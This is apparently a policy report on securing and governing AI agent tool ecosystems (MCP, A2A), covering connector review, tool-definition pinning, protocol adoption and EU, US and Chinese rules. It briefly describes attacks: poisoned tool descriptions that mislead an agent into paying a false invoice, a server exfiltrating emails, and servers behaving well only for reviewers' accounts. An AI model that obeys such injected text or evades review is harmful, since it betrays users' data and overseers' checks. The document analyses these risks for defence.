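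Anthropic automatically scans each server submitted to its directory, which it calls a connector, and by default lists it as "Community". It selects some of the most useful connectors for a closer review, in which staff run every tool, and labels those "Verified". Under Anthropic's written rules, tool descriptions must not contain hidden instructions or tell Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere, and a tool that reads data must be separate from one that changes it.

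The labels mean less than users might assume. Anthropic's *Connector verification* used to say the company had reviewed Verified connectors "for quality and security". The current version says Anthropic tested them for quality and compatibility, and that verification "isn't a security audit". Anthropic also notes that a Community connector's tools get the same access as any other connector's.

Choosing connectors for human review by usefulness makes commercial sense, but a little-used connector that can read a person's whole mailbox might never be reviewed by a person. Anthropic could also select by risk, as Google does when it looks more closely at extensions that ask for access to every website. However, Hsu and colleagues found that malicious extensions often listed dozens of separate Google addresses instead of asking for every site, possibly to avoid the closer review. A directory's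 operator would therefore have to judge what a tool can reach, however it requests access.

Microsoft relies more on technical limits than on reviewers. Its *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) set out five requirements for servers to be listed in a registry built into Windows. Each server must have signed code and a package identity, declare the privileges it needs, pass security tests, and keep its tool definitions fixed while it runs. By default, Windows runs these servers in a separate session under their own user account, away from the user's files, passwords and open programs. In May 2026 the company still described the registry as a prerelease product.

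This separation has two weak points. Microsoft says that permission to read the user's files applies to the host, so once a user approves it for one server, every server the host uses gets it too. The contained servers can also use the internet. If a user gives a harmless server access to their documents, a malicious server could therefore send copies to an attacker.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft (Windows) |
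|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of who is behind the server | Identity check and proof of control over the domain | Contact details, and a promise that the developer controls the server's address | Signed package |
| Servers on the user's own computer | Separate submission route | Only as part of a plugin | Yes, contained by default |
| Changed tool definitions | Held until they pass automated checks | Allowed at any time | Must match the package's manifest |
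| Removal | At any time, without notice; appeal by email | At any time, for any reason | Signatures allow revocation |
| Servers outside the list | Yes, as custom connections | Yes, by entering the address | Yes, by command or by reducing protections |

All three companies let users connect to servers that aren't on their lists. Anthropic accepts any remote server whose address the user knows, although in a company account an owner has to add it. OpenAI allows custom connections for private use. According to Microsoft, Windows users can register a remote server with one command. A Windows setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors" also allows local servers that don't meet the packaging rules.

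Developers need these exceptions to test unfinished servers, and companies need them for internal tools that they have no reason to publish. The exceptions also give attackers a simple way to avoid review. An attacker could set up a website that asks visitors to add an email server by pasting in its address. The warning that the host shows when a visitor adds the server would then be the only protection left, unless the visitor's employer has blocked custom servers.

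### Why approval doesn't freeze a remote server

Suppose OpenAI has approved an email server that runs on its developer's own machine. During the review, OpenAI stored the description of `send_email` and the list of inputs it needs, but not a copy of the program. When a user asks ChatGPT to send a message, the call goes to the developer's machine, where the developer can replace the program at any time. OpenAI's rules allow this without a new submission as long as the server still matches its published definitions. The line of code that copied every message in postmark-mcp would not have changed those definitions.

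A directory's operator could ban unannounced changes, but it couldn't detect most violations because it sees the server's answers but not the code that produced them. Banning all changes would stop developers from fixing security flaws quickly.

Pinning deals with one part of the problem. The host keeps the tool definitions that somebody approved, or a digital fingerprint of them, and doesn't pass different ones to the model without fresh approval. The details differ between companies:

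- OpenAI scans each published server daily. If a definition has changed, ChatGPT continues to use the old one until the new one passes automated checks. New tools stay unavailable until they pass as well, and tools that the developer has deleted disappear after the scan.
- On Windows, Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle* requires the developer to list every tool in the package's manifest. If the running server returns anything different, it can no longer run in the default mode.
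- Anthropic's advice to users is to watch for unexpected changes, because a connector's developer can change its tools at any time.

Pinning a tool's description, like signing it, protects against later changes but not against harmful text that was there from the start. Pinning would also stop a server from quietly adding a tool, such as one that deletes mail. It doesn't protect against harmful text in a tool's results, which change with every call, or restrict what the server does with the data it receives.

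Review also slows legitimate changes. OpenAI used to require a new submission for changed descriptions, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*. In another thread, *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, a developer was reluctant to make small improvements if approval would take another 90 days. Daily scans largely solve the delay for tool definitions, but they replace a reviewer's judgement with software. Developers can also request a scan at any time and read the findings. Honest developers need this, but an attacker could use it to reword a poisoned description until it passes. OpenAI could make that harder by sending any tool that fails several scans to a human reviewer.

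For local servers, a host can pin the program itself by accepting only one signed version. For remote servers, the closest equivalent would be for the host's maker to run the approved code on its own machines. This would be expensive, and many companies would refuse to hand over their code.

Repeated testing takes less work. OpenAI can use the account it asks developers to provide to check that tools work, but the developer knows which account it is and could make the server behave well there. Tests from accounts that look like those of ordinary customers would be more informative. Even those might miss a server that secretly stores a copy of each email, because its answers would be the same.

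Hosts should also be careful about how much they allow based on a developer's own labels. In Claude, a tool marked as read-only can run without asking the user each time. If its developer later makes the tool delete messages but doesn't change the label, pinning won't reveal the change. Limits set by the mail provider protect users better than a label, because a server that can only get read access to the mailbox can't delete messages.

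### What gatekeeping costs

Apple's App Store shows what can happen when users can't install apps that the platform owner hasn't approved. In most countries, people can install ordinary iPhone apps only from Apple's store. Apple reviews every app, and for years it took 30% of most digital sales, or 15% from small developers. In August 2020 Epic Games added its own payment system to its game Fortnite. Apple removed the game, and Epic sued.

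In 2021, Apple won most of the case that Epic Games had brought against it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted that a single store helps protect users from being tricked into installing malware. But she noted that Apple could review an app and then let the developer distribute it elsewhere. Apple's security argument was therefore stronger for reviewing apps than for having the only store. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2023, partly because Epic had not shown that a less restrictive system would work as well.

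The judge ordered Apple to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. Apple allowed links to those options but charged up to 27% on purchases made through them, and in April 2025 the judge found it in contempt of court. The appeals court upheld that finding in December 2025, although it allowed Apple to seek some fee. Epic needed almost five years to win effective relief from one rule. The developer of a small email server could not afford to litigate for that long.

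Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones. The act makes two exceptions for security. The owner of an operating system may take measures to stop outside apps and stores from endangering the system or the device, but only if the measures are strictly necessary and proportionate and the owner justifies them. Under the same conditions, the owner may also offer settings that help users protect themselves, as long as those settings are not the default.

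Apple used the first exception to introduce a basic check, called notarisation, for every iPhone app in the EU, including those from other stores. It covers malware and whether the app works as described. Apple applies its other rules, such as those on content, only to apps in its own store. This is close to the separation the judge described in 2021.

The same separation would suit agents. Anthropic's directory excludes connectors that transfer money, which has obvious security reasons, but it also excludes those that mainly generate images, video or audio with AI. Anthropic lists both exclusions under unsupported uses, apart from its safety rules. A company can choose what it promotes, but if it excludes a server for business reasons, the developer should still be able to get the server checked for hidden instructions. The host could then show the result when a user adds the server by its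 address.

The act may already affect agents on Windows, because the European Commission has designated Windows under it. If a developer complained about Microsoft's default restrictions on local MCP servers, Microsoft would probably have to show that the restrictions were strictly necessary. It could make a good case for running servers in a separate account, but would find it harder to defend a rule that gave its own connectors more access than a competitor's. The act can also cover virtual assistants, which might include ChatGPT or Claude, but its duties apply only to services that the Commission has designated.

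### The platform owners' reply

Apple mainly argues that open systems are less safe. Craig Federighi, its head of software, testified in the Epic case that the Mac, where users can install programs from anywhere, had more malware than Apple found acceptable. Apple also says it rejected more than 1.9 million app submissions in 2024.

Some Apple staff had doubts about the review. At the trial, Epic produced a message in which an Apple anti-fraud engineer compared it to bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight. The Mac comparison is also hard to interpret, because iPhones have had stricter technical limits on what each app can do, and those limits protect users wherever an app comes from. Still, Federighi's point applies to agents in one respect. People who can add any server will sometimes add a malicious one, and few of them can recognize it.

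Companies that run agent directories can also argue that they are far more open than Apple. Anthropic charges nothing for a listing, requires no negotiated contract and says everyone goes through the same review process. Its users can add servers from outside the directory, while most iPhone owners can't install apps from outside the App Store. The comparison with Apple's fees is therefore unfair to current agent directories.

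Connectors that get the same review can still differ in how easily users find them. Anthropic ranks connectors by use, and Claude can suggest connectors from the directory during a conversation but never custom ones. OpenAI chooses which plugins appear on the main pages of its directory, and users have to search for the others. If most people connect whatever their chatbot suggests, a server outside the directory may have hardly any users, even if people can still connect to it and both companies keep their promises.

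### Platform owners and the five questions

The company that makes the host writes its own rules, without the votes or comment periods that even MCP's maintainers have. Its advantage over every other rule-maker is that it can test a tool description on the model that will read it. OpenAI can find out whether a particular sentence misleads ChatGPT, whereas a standards body can only define poisoning in general terms. But each result applies to one model, so the same server may need testing again at Anthropic.

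Checking servers is what these companies do most, and what they could most easily improve. They check servers before listing them, and OpenAI checks again every day. None of the three publishes how many harmful servers it rejects or how long the ones it missed stayed listed. Researchers could measure Google's performance only because Google publishes its reasons for removing some extensions. Chaudhry and colleagues found no published reason for 72% of removals from Chrome's store, and none for any removal from Edge's store. If the makers of agent directories published each removal with a date and a reason, outsiders could repeat these studies, and other directories could act on the information.

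A host's maker can penalize a server more effectively than a registry can, because it can block the host from connecting to that server at all. Removing a server from a directory is weaker, since users who know the address may be able to add it back as a custom connection. For malware, the host should also block the address, just as Chrome disables a dangerous extension that people have already installed.

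Developers can appeal, but the appeal goes to the company that made the decision. Anthropic reserves the right to remove software for any reason without liability, and OpenAI's terms are similar. Users can switch to another chatbot, though they may have to set up all their connections again. Courts and competition authorities can overrule a company, but this can take years, as it did in the Epic case. An independent panel for disputed removals would be quicker, and the companies could share one through the AAIF, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already hold seats.

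Like GitHub with npm, platform owners can remove a single item much faster than they can change the rules for everyone. Google needed almost five years to move Chrome's users to Manifest V3. If the makers of agent directories required pinned definitions and separate file permissions for each server now, while the directories are still young, fewer developers would have to rewrite their work than if the rules came later.

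## How does a written requirement become binding, and what can governments do?

Google could eventually force Chrome's users onto Manifest V3 because it controlled both the browser and the extension store. Nobody has that much control over the internet's basic protocols, and some improvements to their security have taken more than twenty years to spread.

### Why better protocols spread slowly

Websites originally used HTTP, which sends everything unencrypted. The IETF published HTTPS, the encrypted version, in 2000. For years, websites used it mainly for payments, because the card industry required it. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) found that half of the most popular sites still used plain HTTP by default in February 2017. Around 2020, Chrome users made 95–99% of their page visits over HTTPS, up from 30–45% in 2015, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson,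 Acer and colleagues, 2025).

Bucknall and colleagues describe similar delays for three other internet technologies:

| Technology | Purpose | Published | Adoption in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | Provides far more internet addresses than the older IPv4 | 1998 | About half of users |
| DNSSEC | Signs entries in the directory that turns domain names into addresses | 2005 | Below 10% |
| RPKI | Lets networks check who may announce a route to a group of addresses | 2012 | About half |

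A protocol becomes more useful as more people support it. This network effect favors the old version, which everyone already supports. Early adopters of a new version take on the full burden and get little in return until others follow. A company that adopts IPv6 still has to run IPv4 to reach everyone who hasn't, so it pays for two systems. A DNSSEC signature protects only people whose internet provider checks signatures, and a mistake in it can make a website unreachable.

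A site that adopted HTTPS protected its own visitors immediately, whatever other sites did. Some rules for agents have the same advantage. For example, a host can store the tool descriptions its user approved without anyone else's help. A signed record of every agent in a chain is more like DNSSEC, because the record breaks at the first agent that doesn't pass it on.

A2A developers who upgrade first are already at a disadvantage. *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, warns that upgrading a server to version 1.0 without changing its configuration locks out older clients. The operator has to support both versions to keep those clients.

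Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, measured how quickly MCP servers adopted the protocol's July 2026 version. They contacted 1,000 remote servers, chosen at random from the official registry, on 24 October and 24 November, each time trying both the new format and the old opening handshake. In November, 549 servers gave responses that showed which they supported, and 400 of those (73%) supported only the old handshake, down from 80% in October. Seventeen servers answered with MCP's first version, which predates the protocol's login rules.

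The change over that month was also narrower than it looks. Of the 422 old-style servers the researchers could compare across both dates, 27 had added the new version, and 16 of those were under a single domain. They didn't log in anywhere, so they couldn't tell which version most password-protected servers used, and those servers may be better maintained.

The July version benefited operators directly because servers without sessions are easier to spread across many machines, as Jaiswal explains. Operators have less reason to upgrade for a security rule that mostly protects other people.

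### What moved HTTPS, and what could move agents

Bucknall and colleagues credit free certificates, browser warnings and a US government order with making HTTPS widespread. A certificate proves that a website controls its domain name. Certificates used to cost money, and even specialists found them hard to install. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, made them free and automatic, and had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017.

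The equivalent for agents would be a free service that tests MCP servers and Agent Cards automatically. A developer would submit a server, and the service would check its logins, its handling of malformed input and its protocol version. The service would then sign a result that applies only to that version of the server and expires after a few months. The AAIF could pay for this from its membership fees.

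Such a service would have the same limitation as Let's Encrypt, which checks that someone controls a domain but not whether they are honest, so phishing sites can get certificates. Similarly, postmark-mcp could well have passed a test of its logins and inputs.

Browser makers introduced warnings gradually. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people about to enter a password or card number on an HTTP page. In October, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced that Chrome now asks all users for permission before making an insecure connection. Google had first tested this on a small share of users, and the median user saw less than one warning a week.

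People are more likely to take a warning seriously if they rarely see one. If hosts warned about every server that supports only the old version of MCP, the warning would appear for almost three-quarters of the servers that Wang and colleagues could classify. Host makers could start by warning about a smaller group, such as servers that can send messages or delete files and don't require a login, and extend the warning as more servers improve.

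Browser makers can also set deadlines. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, announces that on 15 March 2027 Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities that use one older type of key. Visitors to affected sites will then see a full-page warning. Website owners have a little over three months to replace their certificates. Google didn't need a new internet standard to require this. The makers of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot could set similar deadlines for MCP servers.

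In 2015, the White House budget office required US federal websites to use HTTPS. According to the EFF, a digital-rights group, another agency tracked progress on a public website. Government technologists later reported that federal sites seemed to have adopted HTTPS faster than the rest of the web. A government could similarly require its departments to connect AI agents only to servers that have passed a public test.

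Nobody knows how much each of the three changes contributed. They came within about two years of each other, shortly after revelations about mass surveillance, and Google had also begun to rank HTTPS sites slightly higher in search results.

### What MCP's deprecation policy can force

An unsafe option in a protocol stays dangerous until people stop using it. Under Model Context Protocol's deprecation policy, a feature is active, deprecated or removed. A proposal to deprecate a feature must give a reason and explain how developers can replace it, and any replacement must already be part of the protocol. The minimum notice is twelve months, starting with the release that marks the feature as deprecated. The maintainers deprecated Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), a weak method of registering clients, in July 2026, so the earliest they can remove it is the first release on or after 28 July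 2027.

The core maintainers can shorten the notice to ninety days if a feature has a published security advisory or a known attack and can't be fixed in place. DCR might not qualify despite its record, because servers can reduce the risk by showing the return address clearly on the consent page.

The policy did not cover the biggest change of 2026. Zuplo, which sells API management software, points out that the July release removed sessions and the opening handshake without deprecating them first.

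Removing a feature from the specification doesn't necessarily end its use. The official libraries may continue to support it in older versions of the protocol, and operators can run those versions for as long as clients accept them. The deprecation policy reaches developers mainly through the leading libraries, which must mark deprecated features in their code and should show a warning when a program uses one. Developers who write their own protocol code don't get that warning.

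Tools have no such policy. Lane (2026) points out in *MCP Wrote Itself the Deprecation Policy It Has Not Written for You* that a publisher can mark a whole server as deprecated in the registry, but can't mark a single tool or enter a date when the server will stop working. Only about 1.5% of the 20,359 servers Lane counted had ever been marked as deprecated.

Lane also found that 96.9% of version numbers followed the registry's recommended format, although nobody enforces it. Developers seem willing to follow a rule that is clear and takes almost no effort, but many security rules are unclear and take more work to follow.

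### Tests that most servers never take

MCP does require tests for its official libraries. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a top-tier library to pass every applicable conformance test and a second-tier library to pass 80%. The maintainers can demote a top-tier library if it fails any test for four weeks. They don't grade hosts or servers this way, though anyone may run the tests.

A library can pass every test and still not follow the specification. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the specification's data formats with the checks in the official Python and TypeScript libraries, and used a language model to look for missing checks on behaviour. They confirmed the gaps by reviewing the code and, for data formats, by sending the libraries messages that broke the rules.

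Both libraries had passed all 42 applicable official tests, but the researchers confirmed 13 gaps in the Python library and 19 in the TypeScript one. For example, the Python library accepted 1,001 for a value that must lie between 0 and 1. The researchers also tried two malformed web addresses on 32 public servers, with permission, and all 32 accepted both. Many of these gaps look minor, but an unchecked address can cause harm if another program later opens it.

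According to Model Context Protocol, the maintainers require a conformance test for new features, but the rule isn't retroactive, so some older requirements may remain untested. A program that ignores a recommendation marked SHOULD gets only a warning.

A2A has an official test kit too, but few agent publishers seem to use it. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found Agent Cards from 65 organisations, and a client that follows the specification could read only ten of them. Some publishers had listed their agent's skills in the wrong format, and others had put the card at the wrong address. The documentation for *a2a-compliance*, a separate testing tool, cites a report by A2A's maintainers that compliance in practice is near zero.

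These publishers may not know anything is wrong, because nobody sends them an error message. A registry or host could run the test whenever somebody lists an agent and send them the result. The OpenID Foundation (2026) has also prepared tests of whether MCP clients, gateways and servers work together with company logins.

The AAIF's first certification tests people instead. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Launches MCPA Certification to Validate MCP Expertise* describes the Model Context Protocol Associate (MCPA) as a two-hour multiple-choice exam, 24% of which covers security and governance. A developer who passes may well write safer servers, but nobody examines those servers, so a certified developer could still publish one that lets anybody read a customer database.

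### Reporting a flaw and giving it a number

A server that passes every test may still have a flaw. A researcher who finds one normally tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes the details. Most published flaws get a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE runs with government funding. Security software uses these numbers to find affected programs on a company's computers.

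Hundreds of organisations can assign CVE numbers. Many are software makers that assign them for their own products, and GitHub assigns them for open-source projects. The maker is often the first to decide whether a report describes a flaw, and a researcher who disagrees can appeal within the CVE programme. If a library's maker calls a behaviour "expected", as Anthropic did with MCP's launch commands, researchers may have to report every affected product separately.

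That decision also affects how quickly anyone has to act. A top-tier MCP library must fix a vulnerability within seven days if it scores at least 7 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. The deadline doesn't apply to behaviour that the maintainers consider intended.

CVE numbers can cover flaws in AI products. In 2025 Microsoft assigned one to a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract company data with a prompt injection in an email. But the CVE system works best when users can install a fixed version. Users of a remote server usually can't see which version it is running. A host that resists an attack today may also become vulnerable again when its maker changes the model.

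Deliberately malicious software needs a separate catalogue because it works as its author intended. The OSV database, for example, has its own numbers for malicious packages. A host that checked only CVE numbers could miss a malicious package like postmark-mcp.

The CVE programme also depends heavily on US government funding, which nearly expired in April 2025 before the cybersecurity agency CISA extended the contract. The EU opened its own vulnerability database the following month.

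### NIST's voluntary work on agents

NIST, the US standards agency, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to promote trusted agents and US leadership in the technology. NIST can't order companies to follow its advice. By October the initiative had supported two documents, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Neither sets a requirement. One is a request for comments on agent security. The other is a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, which discusses how companies could use existing standards such as OAuth to identify agents and control their access.

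NIST's voluntary documents can become binding when others refer to them. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance for companies, and a presidential order made federal agencies use it in 2017. Companies also write NIST documents into contracts with their suppliers. A tested guide to agent identity would be a small output, but it could become binding in the same way. It could also give MCP and A2A a common way to avoid losing track of the user when one agent delegates to another.

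### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, sets binding security duties for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

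From then on, manufacturers must assess the risks of a product before they sell it, give it secure default settings, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They must also take care when using other people's components. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The act was not written with agent protocols in mind, and authorities and courts will have to settle many details. It would probably apply to them as follows:

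- **Host applications.** A desktop program such as a coding agent is a product, and its maker has the full duties, including for the MCP library inside it.
- **A company's local server.** If an email provider offers a free server to attract customers to its paid service, the provider is probably a manufacturer, even if the code is open source.
- **A volunteer's local server.** Free software that its author doesn't use to make money is generally outside the act.
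- **Remote servers.** The act covers online services mainly when a product's own manufacturer supplies them as a necessary part of that product. A separate company's remote MCP server would often fall outside.
- **Registries.** Merely hosting other people's open-source packages doesn't count as selling them, so npm and the MCP Registry would mostly avoid these duties.

The duties for host makers could help with the dispute over local servers. Anthropic, LangChain and others each expected the next developer to check the launch command. Under the act, a company that sells a finished product can't defend an unsafe default by saying the library's maintainers intended it. The company has to check the command itself or use a safer library. If enough customers demanded a safer library, the maintainers would have a stronger reason to provide one.

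Organisations that support open-source software without selling it have lighter duties. The act calls them open-source software stewards. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software it helps to develop. Authorities can require a steward to correct problems but can't fine it.

The steward for MCP's official libraries would probably be the Linux Foundation or its company LF Projects, since the AAIF is a fund. Public authorities would then have an organisation to contact, but no say in MCP's specification, because the act regulates products rather than protocol texts. Two people could still veto a change to the protocol, even if all European regulators wanted it.

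The exemption for volunteers is sensible because many would stop publishing if they had to write a risk assessment for a free email tool. But an attacker can pose as a volunteer, and the publisher of postmark-mcp was unlikely to respond to a European authority. For malicious servers like that one, the duties of host makers matter more than those of publishers.

### China's draft guide

China's main committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published a draft guide on agents in April 2026. Such a guide doesn't bind companies by itself. Chinese law distinguishes mandatory national standards from recommended ones, and TC260 can issue guidance before either kind of standard exists.

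An earlier TC260 document shows how such guidance can gain force. In February 2024 the committee published basic security requirements for generative AI services. These were formally only a technical document, but companies used them for the security assessments that regulators required before a public launch. A recommended national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. If regulators start to require similar assessments of agents, companies could in practice have to follow the draft guide to offer agents in China, even if no law yet mentions MCP.

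Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to its industry ministry within two days of learning about them, whether or not anyone is exploiting them. This helps the government warn others, but it also gives it early knowledge of flaws it could use for espionage. Critics of the EU's reporting duty raised a similar concern, and the final act covers only flaws that attackers are already using.

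A company that makes an MCP host for both markets may therefore have to report the same flaw to two governments before a fix exists. One flaw in an MCP library could trigger reports from hundreds of companies, so it would help if the library makers agreed in advance who informs whom.

### Mandates, purchasing rules and liability

| | Mandate | Purchasing rule | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | The law requires certain measures from everyone it covers | A buyer accepts only products that meet its conditions | Injured people can claim compensation |
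| When it acts | Before harm | Before purchase | Mostly after harm |
| Advantage | Reaches companies that wouldn't act voluntarily | The buyer can start small and change the conditions | Lawmakers don't have to choose a technique |
| Weakness for agents | Lawmakers need years to correct a mistake | Little influence on free servers | It is hard to show who caused the harm |

Purchasing rules have a mixed record. The US government's rule in favour of OSI network products failed. In 2005 the White House budget office told agencies to make their main networks able to carry IPv6 by June 2008. Agencies could comply by passing a test and then keep using IPv4. The 2015 HTTPS order worked better. It required websites to use encryption, not just support it. The technology was also mature, and anyone could check whether a site complied.

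A rule for agents should follow the HTTPS example. A ministry could require its agents to use narrow permissions and record every tool call, and check that the running system does both. Requiring only that purchased products support these features would achieve much less.

Governments can also withdraw purchasing rules quickly. From 2022 the US government asked its software suppliers to sign a statement that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office cancelled the common requirement, criticising it as burdensome, and let each agency decide for itself. Quick withdrawal is useful when a rule is mistaken, but suppliers may put off expensive improvements if they expect the next administration to drop it.

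The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will test how well liability works for it. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can presume a defect.

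The directive would still help few victims of an attack like postmark-mcp. It covers injury, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted private data, but not the disclosure of emails alone or a company's lost business. It also exempts free software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for the software's defects, which again puts most of the pressure on the makers of hosts.

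Liability also becomes harder to assign as more companies take part in a task. Suppose an agent pays a false invoice after reading a poisoned tool description. The server's developer wrote the description, the host's developer let it through, the model followed it, and the user may have clicked "approve". Without logs, a court could hardly decide who is liable. Requiring basic records would therefore make liability more effective too.

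### Acting too early or too late

MCP's history shows the danger of writing technical methods into law. If a law passed in the summer of 2025 had required the client registration method that MCP's maintainers then recommended, it would have made Dynamic Client Registration (DCR) compulsory just as experts were abandoning it. Any law that relied on MCP's sessions would have needed an amendment in July 2026.

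Prompt injection creates a harder legal problem, because nobody knows how to prevent it completely. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A literal reading might exclude every agent that reads email. The act ties the requirement to the manufacturer's risk assessment, so authorities will more likely ask whether the manufacturer has limited the damage an injection can do. They should confirm this before December 2027. Otherwise, cautious companies may withhold useful agents from Europe, and less cautious ones may claim their models are immune.

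Waiting also creates more work, because every month adds servers that somebody will later have to change or block. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the difficulty of securing the internet after it was built is a minimum estimate of the difficulty with agents. They don't show that MCP is already that hard to secure, but the slow move to its July version suggests that coordination is becoming a problem.

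Lawmakers can avoid much of this dilemma by imposing duties that will still make sense after the protocol changes. They could require every commercial server to have a named owner, a public address for reporting flaws, a deadline for repairs, and a duty to warn users when the server turns out to be unsafe. None of these requirements depends on a particular message format. The Cyber Resilience Act already sets similar duties for products, and the EU could extend them to commercial remote servers that can change or send a user's data.

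A few technical requirements are also mature enough to make binding now. Engineers have used encrypted connections, exact matching of return addresses and PKCE (the protection for OAuth login codes) for years, and tests can check all three. Identity across chains of agents isn't ready, because the IETF and the A2A maintainers are still working out how to do it. Governments could first pay for trial implementations and independent tests of such features, and require them only after different companies' products have worked together in ordinary use.

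## Will the agent ecosystem fragment, and would that make it less secure?

A security rule in MCP protects only people whose software uses a version of MCP that contains the rule. If developers split across several protocols, versions and stores, somebody has to write, test and fix each safeguard several times.

The ecosystem could split in four ways. Companies may release rival protocols for the same job. Developers may stay on an old version that doesn't work with the new one. Two programs may use the same protocol but have different safeguards because some extensions are optional. Closed directories and national rules may shut a server out of one market even though it works in another. Old versions are probably causing more trouble now than rival protocols, which get most of the attention.

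### Which protocols compete with each other

IBM's *What are AI agent protocols?* lists seven protocols and omits newer ones for shopping, payments and advertising. Many of these protocols do different jobs, and Xiong and colleagues describe the field as layers that fit together rather than a contest that one protocol has to win. That is mostly right, though some layers have several competing protocols.

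| Protocol | Main job | Relation to MCP and A2A |
|---|---|---|
| ACP (Agent Communication Protocol) | Messages between agents | Merged into A2A in August 2025 |
| ANP (Agent Network Protocol) | Messages between agents, without a central operator | Rival to A2A |
| LMOS, from the Eclipse Foundation | Describing, finding and connecting agents and tools | Overlaps with both |
| Agora | Lets agents agree on a protocol of their own, written partly in ordinary language | Alternative approach to A2A's job |
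| AGNTCY, with its messaging system SLIM | Finding agents and carrying messages securely | Partly overlaps with A2A |
| AG-UI | Connects an agent to the app a person sees | Different job |
| AP2 | Payments by agents | Extends A2A |
| UCP | Shopping by agents | Can run over either |
| AdCP and AAMP | Buying and selling advertising | Rivals to each other |

IBM's page still lists ACP as a separate protocol, although IBM merged it into A2A. A developer who chose ACP from that list would be starting on a protocol that its makers have left.

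Cisco leads AGNTCY. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025), an early proposal to the IETF, noted that AGNTCY, MCP and A2A partly overlap. But Cisco also has a seat on A2A's steering committee, so it has little reason to turn AGNTCY into a full rival.

The clearest rivalry is in advertising, between AdCP, which comes from a group of companies that includes Scope3, and AAMP, which comes from the industry's standards group, IAB Tech Lab. The two protocols overlap on 13 functions, according to an IAB Tech Lab executive (Rijo, 2026, *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*), so advertisers have to choose one or pay for both. The technology chief of the advertising company Adform says that neither is in large-scale use (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*), so a merger now would force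 few people to rewrite anything.

Shopping protocols have a similar rivalry. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol (also ACP, but unrelated to IBM's) in September 2025, and Google has since released UCP. Adweek's *A Guide to the New, Wide World of Agentic Advertising* (2026) describes the result as a "fast-growing maze". But some of these protocols run on top of MCP and A2A, so two shops could use different order formats and still share a login method. According to the blog vibeagentmaking.pages.dev, UCP can use either MCP or A2A to carry its messages, and AP2 adds signed payment permissions to A2A.

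### How far the industry has come together

The main AI companies have mostly moved towards the same protocols. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* recounts that OpenAI began to support MCP in March 2025, four months after Anthropic released it, and later co-wrote an extension to it with Anthropic. IBM dropped its own protocol and adopted A2A. Xiong and colleagues say the AAIF was founded to prevent incompatible "vendor silos". It now houses MCP, A2A and eight other projects.

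Sharing a foundation doesn't make MCP and A2A compatible, because they still have separate specifications, maintainers and message formats. A2A's position is also less settled than MCP's, because nobody has a good count of who uses it. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* counts supporters, but *Google A2A Protocol in 2026* points out that supporters don't necessarily run the protocol in production.

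A much lower number appeared in November in a picture caption in Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026), which reads "only 5 of 22 AI firms use it". The caption has no source, no list of the 22 firms and no definition of "use". Counting companies that publish an Agent Card, sell products with A2A built in, or depend on A2A for their own work could give three different totals. The same article names seven companies whose products support A2A, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so a count based on products could easily exceed five. Until somebody can repeat the count, the figure is poor evidence that A2A is failing.

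Download counts aren't much better evidence of adoption. According to the personal site veda.ng, MCP's library is downloaded far more than A2A's on npm, but large AI companies include MCP's library in their own packages. Many developers therefore download it without choosing it. The gap in adoption is probably real, and it suggests that a rival could still take over the connections between agents more easily than those between agents and tools.

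### Old versions that stay in use

MCP's July 2026 release broke with the earlier standard by removing the opening handshake and sessions, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. Most of the servers that Wang and colleagues could classify in November still supported only the old format, so a host has to support both formats to reach every server.

Supporting both old and new versions creates a security problem as well as extra work. A malicious server can claim to support only an old version to try to make the host skip newer checks. Hosts can prevent much of this by applying the new checks to old-version connections too, wherever the old format allows it. Browser makers faced a similar problem in 2014, when Google researchers showed that attackers could push browsers back to SSL 3.0, an encryption protocol from 1996, and then read parts of the traffic. The lasting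 solution was to remove SSL 3.0 from browsers.

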